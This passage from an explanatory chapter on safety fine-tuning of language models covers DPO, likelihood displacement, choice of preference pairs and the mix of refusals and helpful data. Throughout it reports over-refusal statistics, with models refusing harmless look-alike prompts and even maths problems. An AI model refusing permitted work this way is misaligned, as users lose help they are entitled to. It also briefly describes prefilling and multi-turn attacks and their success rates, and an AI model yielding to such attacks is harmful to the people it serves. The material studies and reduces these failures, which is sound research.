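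Even so, the assistant trained on them refused more than half of the hard look-alikes. It was also less safe, answering 25.3% of another set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, compared with 8.2% for the assistant trained with Alpaca data. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce needless refusals by having rewards compete during safety training.

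## Direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on preference pairs, without the reward model that RLHF needs. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where it performed about as well as PPO-based RLHF or better, with almost no tuning. They left open how well a DPO-trained model handles requests unlike its training data, compared with one trained against an explicit reward. This matters a good deal for refusals, because people who want harmful help will try requests that the developer didn't foresee.

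### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation is derived from the RLHF objective, which is the average score r(x, y) minus β times the divergence from the starting model π₀. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation in four steps.

1. Write down the model that maximises the objective. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

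   π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

   The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice.

2. Solve for the score:

   r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

3. Put this score into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same request, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels.

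4. Replace the ideal model π\* with the model in training, π, and minimise the same loss that a reward model would have, the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice.

Let d(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The DPO loss for one pair is then

loss = − log σ( β [ d(chosen) − d(rejected) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

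For the phishing request, the pair might be a refusal and a finished email. Training computes the probability of both texts under the current model and under a frozen copy of the starting model, then adjusts the current model's weights to raise the refusal's probability relative to the email's. The model doesn't have to generate text during training, so DPO takes much less compute than PPO.

The derivation doesn't show one important difference between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever answers the model gives. The DPO loss contains only the two answers in the pair, so it doesn't directly penalise a change in the probability of any other answer. The two methods share an optimum in theory, but Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) point out in *Suan* that practical training rarely converges. The corrections the loss makes during training therefore matter more than the optimum.

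### How the loss can fall while refusals become rarer

Before training, neither log-probability has changed, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training with β = 0.1 then lowers the refusal's log-probability by 2 and the harmful answer's by 20, the term inside σ is 0.1 × (−2 + 20) = 1.8, and the loss falls to 0.153. By this measure training has gone well, but the refusal is now only e^−2, or 14%, as likely as it was.

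The lost probability has to go to other answers. For example, a model might originally give this refusal 50% of the time, the rejected phishing email 30% of the time, and a differently worded phishing email the remaining 20%. After the same changes, the refusal has a probability of 7% and the rejected email almost none, which leaves 93% for the other email. The model now helps with the fraud 93% of the time instead of 50%.

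In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same refusal in other words. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

They first produced it in a very simple setting, where they gave a model one statement and used DPO to train it to prefer one single-token reply to another. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, so the meaning of the reply stayed the same. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. These figures are averages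 over ten runs with different statements, measured when the fall was largest.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a list of numbers, and so does the text so far. To score a token, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. In a simplified example, each list has two numbers, one for agreement and one for mildness. "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 2). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's list in the direction of the difference between them, which is (0, 2). The agreement numbers cancel because both are −3. A step of (0, 2) raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4, so "Yes" overtakes "No" if training continues.

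Refusal data can have the same structure. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, each write two answers to harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. When both answers were of the same type, a small reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

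DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, so a conflict with helpfulness data can't explain the result. After training, the models complied with some requests they had originally refused twice.

The experiment shows how badly DPO can go wrong with this kind of data, but it doesn't show that DPO usually reduces refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that the displacement is often harmless in that setting.

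### Repairs to the loss

Raising β limits a model's drift less dependably in DPO than in RLHF, where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting version. Reaching a loss of 0.153 in DPO takes a gap of 18 between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers when β = 0.1, and a gap of 180 when β = 0.01, so a very small β encourages extreme changes. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama 3.1 with β = 0.01, its answers became so poor that the attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. But changing β didn't limit the model's drift predictably. Earlier work they cite found that DPO also does worse at β = 1 and above, with the best results near 0.1.

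Another repair adds an SFT term for the chosen answer:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(chosen | request).

With this term, lowering the refusal's log-probability by 2 adds a penalty of 2λ. The term prevented the drop in refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that such a term largely suppressed the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood, but the paper did not test whether the likelihood would have fallen in the same set-up without the term.

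In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the size of DPO's corrections. Each correction is proportional to 1 − σ(β × gap), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.14 once the gap reaches 18. The corrections therefore shrink once the refusal has gained enough on the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still unlikely, whereas in SFT they shrink only as the refusal itself becomes likely.

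Their method, DOOR, gives the two answers separate terms:

loss = − log π(refusal | request, start of a harmful answer) − (2/β) log σ( −β d(harmful) ).

The first term is SFT on examples that include the first few words of a harmful answer, such as "Dear Mr Jones, your account has been", so that the model learns to refuse from there. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Its effect fades once that probability has fallen far enough, but the first term continues to train the model to refuse. A second version, W-DOOR, also gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot".

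Zhao and colleagues tested the methods against prefilling, an attack in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer. The attack succeeded on 21.0% of requests to a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO, 5.5% with DOOR and 3.4% with W-DOOR. SFT on refusals that followed harmful openings reduced the rate to 7.1%, so most of the improvement over DPO seems to come from simply imitating refusals placed after such openings. None of the methods helped much against attacks spread over several messages, which succeeded 52.1% of the time against both the original and the DPO model, 48.9% against DOOR and 44.7% against W-DOOR.

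Cherednichenko and Klypa look at a different weakness. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight of 0.5, even pairs the model already gets right. Their method, Suan, bases the weight on how likely the two answers are now, instead of how much their likelihoods have changed. If the refusal is already 100 times as likely as the harmful answer, Suan's weight is about 0.004. Once the model refuses reliably, training should therefore push it less towards refusing even more. A second term counters displacement by penalising any change, up or down, in either answer's probability from its starting value.

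Cherednichenko and Klypa compared four methods, including their own, Suan, on base models from eight families after SFT on everyday instructions. DPO made the models much safer but also increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. IPO, an older variant that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever-larger one, caused little over-refusal but improved safety only marginally. Suan came close to DPO on safety without its side effects. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because they tuned it but ran the other methods with their published default settings. Zbib and colleagues found that DPO increased over-refusal in some Arabic-capable models and reduced it in others.

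Dozens of modified DPO losses now exist, and some scepticism about new ones is reasonable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li that compared 20 variants with the original and found that none beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. Changing the pairs of answers used for training may help more than changing the loss.

### Which answers to pair

A refusal and a compliant answer make a clear pair, since the difference between them is the behaviour the developer wants to teach. Two refusals differ mainly in tone or wording. That difference can be worth teaching if one is curt and the other offers an alternative, but Razin and colleagues saw refusals collapse in this situation. The refusal rate also fell when they trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

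To find the dangerous pairs, they developed a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let S be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of an answer. Then

CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen).

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. In tests on general preference data, training on the pairs with the highest scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers the most, and training on those with the lowest scores raised it. The amount of wording the two answers shared did not predict this. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data. Long rejected answers tend to score higher, so the researchers corrected for length when they applied the measure to refusals.

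Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made the models refuse more often than before training, and the increase was larger than the one from adding the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that made the refusal rate fall again. A developer who filters this way has to collect perhaps ten or twenty times as many pairs as training uses, at least if the starting model already refuses most harmful requests.

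Preference labels can also favour harmful answers. An annotator may prefer a fluent phishing email to a clumsy refusal, and DPO would then train the model to help. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that also uses labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps the preference. It discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, which would have removed 35% of the safety pairs that Meta collected for Llama 2.

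SafeDPO also subtracts a margin Δ inside σ when the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one isn't. With Δ = 1, the loss in the worked example is 0.371 instead of 0.153, so training widens the gap between the two answers for longer. It can still lower the likelihood of both. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that SafeDPO markedly reduced the likelihood of preferred answers, as DPO did, and also increased over-refusal.

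A developer also has to decide who writes the answers. One common recipe takes the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this against several alternatives on six models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They first gave every model SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, then built pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts in different ways and ran DPO. GPT-4o rated the answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. Three of the six models had these attack success rates:

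| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 3% | 29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the second and fourth rows. With 100 requests, the margin of error is up to about 10 points either way, so the gap between 3% and 5% could easily be chance. The disadvantage of using GPT-4o's answers directly is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in all six models. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

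Wang and colleagues think the models learned a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. DPO can widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers by making everything that sounds like GPT-4o more likely, whether or not it is a refusal. The researchers couldn't identify the feature responsible. In a similar set-up that used human-chosen answers, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the answers' lengths, 60% after they removed formatting differences, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

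The scoring method affects these results considerably. Wang and colleagues also counted attacks as successful whenever the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the Llama 2 model trained on its own answers failed 66% of the time, compared with 10% when GPT-4o judged the answers. Training on pairs drawn from all 11 models did better on the phrase check, with a failure rate of 42%. Many of the answers that only the phrase check counted as failures were presumably safe but worded unusually, or only moderately harmful. The study didn't measure over-refusal.

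On-policy data (the model's own answers) therefore looks like the better default, but it isn't sufficient. Refusals collapsed when Razin and colleagues used on-policy pairs, and their models did well on a set of human-labelled answers from many different models. The two studies are compatible if the answers in a good pair differ clearly in whether they refuse and as little as possible in style. Two samples from one model usually share a style, so the developer has to select pairs that differ in behaviour.

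### Pairs that produced over-refusal

Good pairs are harder to select when the model already behaves well. Kumarage and colleagues found this when they wanted to use DPO to improve a Mistral model they had fine-tuned on safety demonstrations that included reasoning about policies. Following the usual procedure, they sampled several answers to each of 3,000 new prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests. They ranked the answers with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, and paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. But the reasoning in both followed the safety policies closely, so there was little to distinguish them.

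After DPO on such pairs, safety reached 100%, but accuracy on the XSTest look-alikes fell from 91.84% to 51.82%. The model refused almost half the harmless questions of the "kill weeds" type. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, similar-looking pairs had made models refuse less. The ranking may be one reason for the difference. If a safety classifier ranks two acceptable answers, it will tend to rank the more cautious one higher, and DPO then teaches the model to be more cautious in general.

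Kumarage and colleagues tried to widen the contrast between chosen and rejected answers by making the rejected ones worse. They used a second model, the "ear-whisperer", to write misleading statements, which they added to the prompt when sampling rejected answers. Over 100 rounds, they refined these statements to draw out more harmful reasoning. The chosen answers came from the same model without the misleading statements, so the two answers in each pair differed clearly in whether they followed the policy.

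With these pairs, accuracy on the look-alikes was 80.67%, much better than with ordinary sampling but 11 points below the model before DPO. Safe answers to unsafe requests from real conversations rose from 85.95% to 94.22%, while resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed, at 94.91% compared with 94.04%. Operators may differ on whether the gain in safe answers justifies doubling the number of needless refusals. The approach works less well on models with strong safety training, because misleading statements alone may not get them to produce a bad answer.

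### Three failed attempts in Brazilian Portuguese

Even well-chosen pairs and good training statistics don't guarantee that a model will refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion weights refuse harmful requests. The first two used an earlier generation of the model.

The first attempt used ready-made pairs from a Portuguese dataset, with no answers from the model itself. It over-optimised and safety didn't improve. For the second, the team paired the model's own harmful answers with good refusals and set β to 0.1. A first round of 24 steps had almost no effect. A second round of 153 steps produced these statistics:

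- The model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly 100% of training pairs.
- The average margin, β × [d(chosen) − d(rejected)], reached 1.03.
- The chosen refusals contributed +0.85 to that margin, so they had become more likely.

Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its behaviour hadn't changed even on prompts from its training data.

The chosen refusals became more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. With β = 0.1, a contribution of 0.85 means that a refusal's log-probability rose by 8.5, making it about 4,900 times as likely. But an answer that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only five in a million. Menezes and colleagues explain that the training statistics compare two finished texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it picks when it writes freely. If most of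 the gain falls on later tokens, the model will keep starting its answers with compliance and never reach those tokens.

Only 16 requests were tested, so the true refusal rate could have been as high as 19%. The training may also have been too weak. Kumarage and colleagues likewise trained only a small set of added weights, but they used a learning rate 50 times as high and changed their model's behaviour substantially. A third attempt, on the new generation of the model, used about 28,400 harmless–harmful pairs from another public dataset, along with a second dataset, but didn't make the model safer either.

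SFT worked after DPO had failed. The team trained the new model on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers and general instructions. It refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, compared with roughly 1–3% before. The team read the remaining answers and found only one that actually complied. The model also refused 9.2% of 184 requests that it should have answered. The difference on harmful requests is much too large to be sampling error, and it shows that DPO was the wrong first step for this model, which had almost no tendency to refuse for DPO to strengthen.

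### Why DPO usually follows SFT

A model that never refuses can't generate its own refusals for the preference pairs, and training it with DPO to prefer a refusal over a rejected answer may do little to make very unlikely refusals common. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make them common, because its corrections are largest for the least likely tokens. When the chosen answers come from another source, SFT also brings the starting model closer to them, which is why Rafailov and colleagues include SFT on the chosen answers in their recipe. Cherednichenko and Klypa doubt that this step fully restores the assumptions behind DPO's derivation.

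Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, measured what the SFT step contributes. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model that already followed instructions, and trained it in six languages. About 15% of the training pairs concerned safety, and two other models wrote the answers for these pairs. The remaining pairs combined translated answers from a public preference dataset with answers from one of the two models. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained one version of the model with DPO alone and another with SFT on the preferred answers, followed by DPO.

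Human annotators judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 38.3% after DPO alone and 30.5% after both SFT and DPO. GPT-4 judged far fewer answers harmful, 22.3% after DPO alone and 14.4% after both steps, but it also found the model trained with both steps safer. Skipping SFT also made ordinary answers worse. GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's 48% of the time after DPO alone, compared with 71% after both steps.

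With SFT alone, 25.6% of answers were harmful by the human count, slightly fewer than with SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO raised the win rate on ordinary answers from 67.4% to 71%, but it didn't make the model safer. For refusals, a developer should test the SFT model before assuming that DPO will help.

### ORPO and KTO

Two relatives of DPO often appear in comparisons. Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne introduced odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) in 2024. It combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no frozen copy of the starting model:

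loss = SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ log σ( log [ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] ).

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer isn't at a disadvantage for being long. If p is 0.5 for a refusal and 0.25 for a phishing email, the odds are 1 and 1/3, their ratio is 3, and the second term is 0.288λ. The SFT term raises the refusal's probability throughout, much like the term that Razin and colleagues added to DPO.

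Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues also introduced in 2024, doesn't need pairs. Each training example is a single answer with a label saying whether it is good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In its simplest form, with equal weight on good and bad answers, the loss is

1 − σ( β [ d(y) − z ] ) for a good answer, and 1 − σ( β [ z − d(y) ] ) for a bad one,

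where z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With z = 0 and β = 0.1, lowering a refusal's log-probability by 2 raises the loss on that refusal from 0.50 to 0.55, however far the harmful answer has fallen.

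## Balancing refusals against ordinary help in the training data

SFT, RLHF and DPO all depend on the mix of requests in the training data. Zbib and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to refuse everything when it is trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals. They trained five instruction-following models that can write Arabic, including two that specialise in it (ALLaM and Fanar), using 32 examples per step.

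| Model | Before training | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.3 / 86.0 | 30.0 / 92.3 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Fanar 9B | 29.2 / 74.6 | 46.3 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 99.9 | 96.8 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4 / 79.9 | 26.5 / 92.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.0 | 9.5 / 72.3 | 15.7 / 85.2 | 37.8 / 95.7 | 82.8 / 100 |
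| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 / 70.0 | 9.4 / 74.2 | 18.4 / 92.0 | 65.6 / 99.7 | 85.4 / 99.8 |

ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused almost every harmless prompt after 10 training steps (320 examples), and the Qwen models refused more than 80% of them by step 30. At step 10, Qwen 7B's refusal rates were about as good as the best the team later got from it with mixed data, so stopping there would have worked well. But five steps later its refusal rate on harmless prompts had doubled, and ALLaM's rose from 30% to 99.9% between two consecutive measurements, so it would be hard to stop at the right moment every time.

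A simplified calculation shows what harmless examples contribute. Suppose part of a model's tendency to refuse is general and applies to all requests alike. A refusal demonstration raises this tendency in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of refusing that request. A harmless request with a helpful answer lowers it in proportion to p. If refusals make up a share f of the examples, the general tendency settles when

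f × (1 − H) = (1 − f) × B,

with H and B measured on the training requests. With f at 100%, nothing holds B down. At an H of 90%, the balance is at a B of 0.5% if f is 5%, and 4.3% if f is 30%. Real models also learn to tell requests apart, so the formula shows the direction of the effect and not its actual size. It also applies only to harmless requests like those in the training data, and the ones a model wrongly refuses are often of a different kind.

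The problem also occurs outside Arabic. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to 2–3%, but raised the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32–36%. The refusal rate barely changed in a control run, so the adversarial data caused the increase, not fine-tuning itself.

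### Words that merely accompany harm

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. The phishing request contains "write an email", "an old man" and "bank", and a model trained to refuse it may learn to associate them all with refusing. Xue and colleagues define a "refusal trigger" as what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful intent is removed. In one of their examples, the harmful request is for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the trigger is a request for how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. The team checked that GPT-4o would answer each trigger.

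The team tested these triggers on the version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 100% after SFT on refusals alone. Adding everyday Alpaca examples, with 80% of the weight in the loss, only reduced the rate to 71%. Rewriting the triggers to be less like the original requests lowered it further, to 45% for the vaguest versions, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. The everyday requests that a Llama 2 model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal states than those it answered, a correlation that is consistent with these results but doesn't establish a cause.

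The obvious remedy is to train on the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues did this in their reinforcement learning experiment. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca.

| Harmless data used in SFT | Maths problems refused | Everyday requests refused | Hard look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
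| No safety training | 0% | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Alpaca | 95.8% | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Triggers | 1.0% | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The Alpaca result is suspiciously bad. Bianchi and colleagues also mixed refusals with Alpaca, but they reported exaggerated caution on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, not on school maths. Something else in the training setup, perhaps the weight given to refusals, probably contributed. Even so, the triggers did far better with about one ninetieth as much harmless data.

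The harmless examples also made the model less safe, and how much less depended on how closely they resembled the harmful ones. When trained on looser rewrites of the triggers instead, the model answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests but refused 55% of the everyday ones. A developer can therefore adjust the balance by choosing closer or more distant examples, without changing their number.

The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on statements of refusal ("I can't help with that"), on reasons for refusing, or on both. Models trained only on reasons refused the fewest harmless requests, whether the safety set had 256 or 2,048 examples. This may be because the statement is much the same for every request, while a reason has to mention what is wrong with the particular request.

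### Five models in Arabic

In their main SFT experiment, Zbib and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests from an Arabic translation of BeaverTails with helpful examples from a general Arabic instruction set. Refusals made up 5% to 30% of the mixture. Across the whole study, they tested 130 runs on 12,077 prompts written by people. For each model, they selected the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%, then applied DPO. Cells again show B, then H.

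| Model | Before training | Selected mixture | Refusals in mixture | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 5% | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 20% | not measured |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 5% | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 5% | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 5% | 13.7 / 89.5 |

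SFT improved both rates for ALLaM and Fanar, which started with the most needless refusals. The other three models gained 13 to 23 points on H but lost 10 to 13 on B. Four models did best with 5% refusals in the training data, which Lu and colleagues describe as often enough for safe answers to most toxic prompts. This was the smallest share tested, so a smaller one might have been better. Fanar needed more, since 5% left it at 8.6/79.0.

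Large shares of refusals raised B more than H. Going from 5% to 30% refusals increased Qwen 7B's H from 92.0% to 96.0% and its B from 18.8% to 30.6%. Raising the target for H from 90% to 95% increased B by 8 to 23 points in four of the models, and none of Fanar's SFT runs reached the higher target. The 23-point figure is for ALLaM and probably overstates the increase, because another ALLaM run just missed the target with an H of 94.8% and a B of 24.3%, only 8 points above the selected mixture's B.

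The results are weak evidence about exact ratios. Zbib and colleagues tested six mixtures on ALLaM, five on Fanar and three on each of the others, and didn't equalise the amount of training. Most runs used a single random seed. Five ALLaM runs with the same 20% share of refusals ranged from 12.2% to 25.8% on B and from 83.9% to 94.7% on H, which is about as much as scores differed between ratios. The team also selected mixtures using the same prompts they report scores on, which slightly inflates the scores of the selected mixtures.

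Nearly all of this concerns Modern Standard Arabic, the language of the harmful training requests. On harmful requests in Arabizi, H after SFT ranged from 34.8% to 88.6%. Every model improved on its starting rate, but the refusals transferred only partly.

### What the preference pairs taught

The DPO data consisted of 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. For harmful requests, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer. For harmless requests, a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal. The same training made Llama refuse more of both kinds of request, while ALLaM and both Qwen models refused fewer harmful requests and no more harmless ones than before. The two sets of pairs train opposite behaviors, and which has the stronger effect seems to depend on the model.

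The harmless pairs had less influence than one would expect. In one variant, these pairs contrasted two helpful answers, so nothing in them discouraged refusal. Qwen 7B ended at 14.8/90.5 and Llama at 28.3/94.5, close to the results in the table. Perhaps the harmless requests, taken from a general preference collection, were too unlike the harmful ones to change how the models responded to requests they were wrongly refusing. The variant also produced one very bad Llama run, at 74.8/89.3. A second run, which differed only in how the team had ordered the file before the software reshuffled it, reached 29.5/94.9.

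DPO appears to work much better in a study of Hausa, a West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 machine-translated safety examples that people had corrected. The model then refused 40.5% of 200 harmless prompts. DPO cut this to 11.0%, and a judge model still rated every answer to 500 harmful prompts as safe. With 7,000 uncorrected translations added, the model refused 24.5% of the harmless prompts after SFT and 11.0% after DPO.

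The model can't have learned directly from the preference pairs to answer harmless questions, because the paper describes no pairs with harmless prompts. The corrected pairs contrasted refusing a harmful request with complying. In the uncorrected pairs, both answers were safe, which may explain why adding them didn't change the result of DPO.

The sample answers suggest, less encouragingly, that the model scored well after DPO because its Hausa was too poor for it to give a dangerous answer. The same was true before any training, when it also had a perfect safety score and refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model gave a garbled description of the shop. After SFT on the corrected examples, it told the user not to steal, but after DPO it again gave a garbled description, much like the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of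 its answers to harmful prompts was 0.021 before training, 0.238 after SFT and 0.023 after DPO.

DPO therefore seems to have undone most of what SFT had taught, including the needless refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues credit DPO with more precise refusals, but they warn that refusal rates are unreliable when a model can barely use the language. Their "refusal rate" of 100% measures only the absence of harmful content, and in several of the published examples the model doesn't refuse.

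### Harmless counterparts from the same template

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turn harmful requests into harmless ones that keep nearly all of the wording. A language model replaces the phrases that make a request harmful with labelled blanks, then fills the blanks with harmless text. For example, "Write an email that tricks an old man into…" could end with handing over his bank password or with coming to his own surprise party. A model trained on both versions has to use the ending to decide whether to refuse.

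The training part of the resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, covers 44 languages. A judge model accepted only 52% of the harmless candidates for this part, because many were still unsafe or no longer made sense. It sorted the accepted ones into requests that are safe to answer in full and requests that need a careful partial answer. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, so some of the over-refusal measured with this data may be reasonable caution.

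The SFT mixture was 10.5% refusals, 16% helpful answers to the counterparts and similar requests, and 73.5% general instructions. Neuwinger and colleagues added short harmless requests because almost all the short tasks in the safety data were otherwise paired with refusals, and the model could have learned to refuse requests just for being short.

They then ran DPO on the model's own answers. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, this produced 58,272 pairs, of which 91% were for harmless requests, with a helpful answer marked as better than a refusal. Few pairs were for harmful requests because the fine-tuned model almost never complied with them. If the model hadn't refused a harmless request, the team instructed it to refuse and used that refusal in the pair. The table shows results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in 60 languages. Each cell gives the rate before training,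 after SFT and after DPO.

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless counterparts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |

Even with matched counterparts, SFT increased needless refusals in all three models. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a second judge count only complete refusals, most of that increase disappeared, which means the models were mainly hedging or giving partial answers. DPO reduced needless refusals in every case, unlike in the Arabic study. Two likely reasons are that a large majority of the preference pairs favoured helping and that the harmless requests closely resembled the harmful ones.

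The improvement didn't extend to every kind of harmless prompt. On OR-Bench, DPO raised the refusal rate from 27.4% to 34.6% for Apertus and from 26.4% to 49.8% for Olmo, though the team estimates that about a fifth of those prompts are in fact harmful. The two stages also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.0% to 68.5%, possibly because of the quality of the general instructions.

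One comparison suggests that the kind of harmless example matters more than the overall share of refusals. The team also trained the base version of Apertus on the safety data alone, about 40% of which is refusals. This model refused 12.5% of the harmless counterparts, compared with 13.5% when the general instructions were included. In the Arabic study, a 30% share of refusals among generic helpful examples produced a B of 28–36% in four models. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is loose.

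The general instructions were still useful. Without them, Apertus refused 38.7% of a set of harmless cybersecurity prompts instead of 4.6%, and scored 6.5 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Model size

Meta found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed a higher ratio of safety data to helpfulness data than the 70-billion-parameter version to reach similar safety. The larger version also achieved a better balance between harmful answers and needless refusals, which Meta attributed to a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless requests that resemble them. Meta had used these harmless look-alikes to test Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it also trained on them, with a higher proportion in the more difficult risk areas. It chose a different data mixture for each model size.

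Small models may need more refusals in their training data, but they also tend to overgeneralise from them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the adversarial data raised refusals of plain harmless prompts to 32–36% in the 8-billion-parameter model and to 44–55% in the 3-billion-parameter model. For a small model, adding refusals together with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is probably safer than adding refusals alone.

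### Choosing a mixture

A mixture that works for one model can fail on another, so Zbib and colleagues recommend a procedure instead of a ratio. The version below includes some details from other studies.

1. **Measure the starting model.** Estimate H and B on requests like those the model will receive, and check some of the judge's labels by hand. ALLaM and Qwen 7B started 16 points apart on H, so they needed different amounts of correction.

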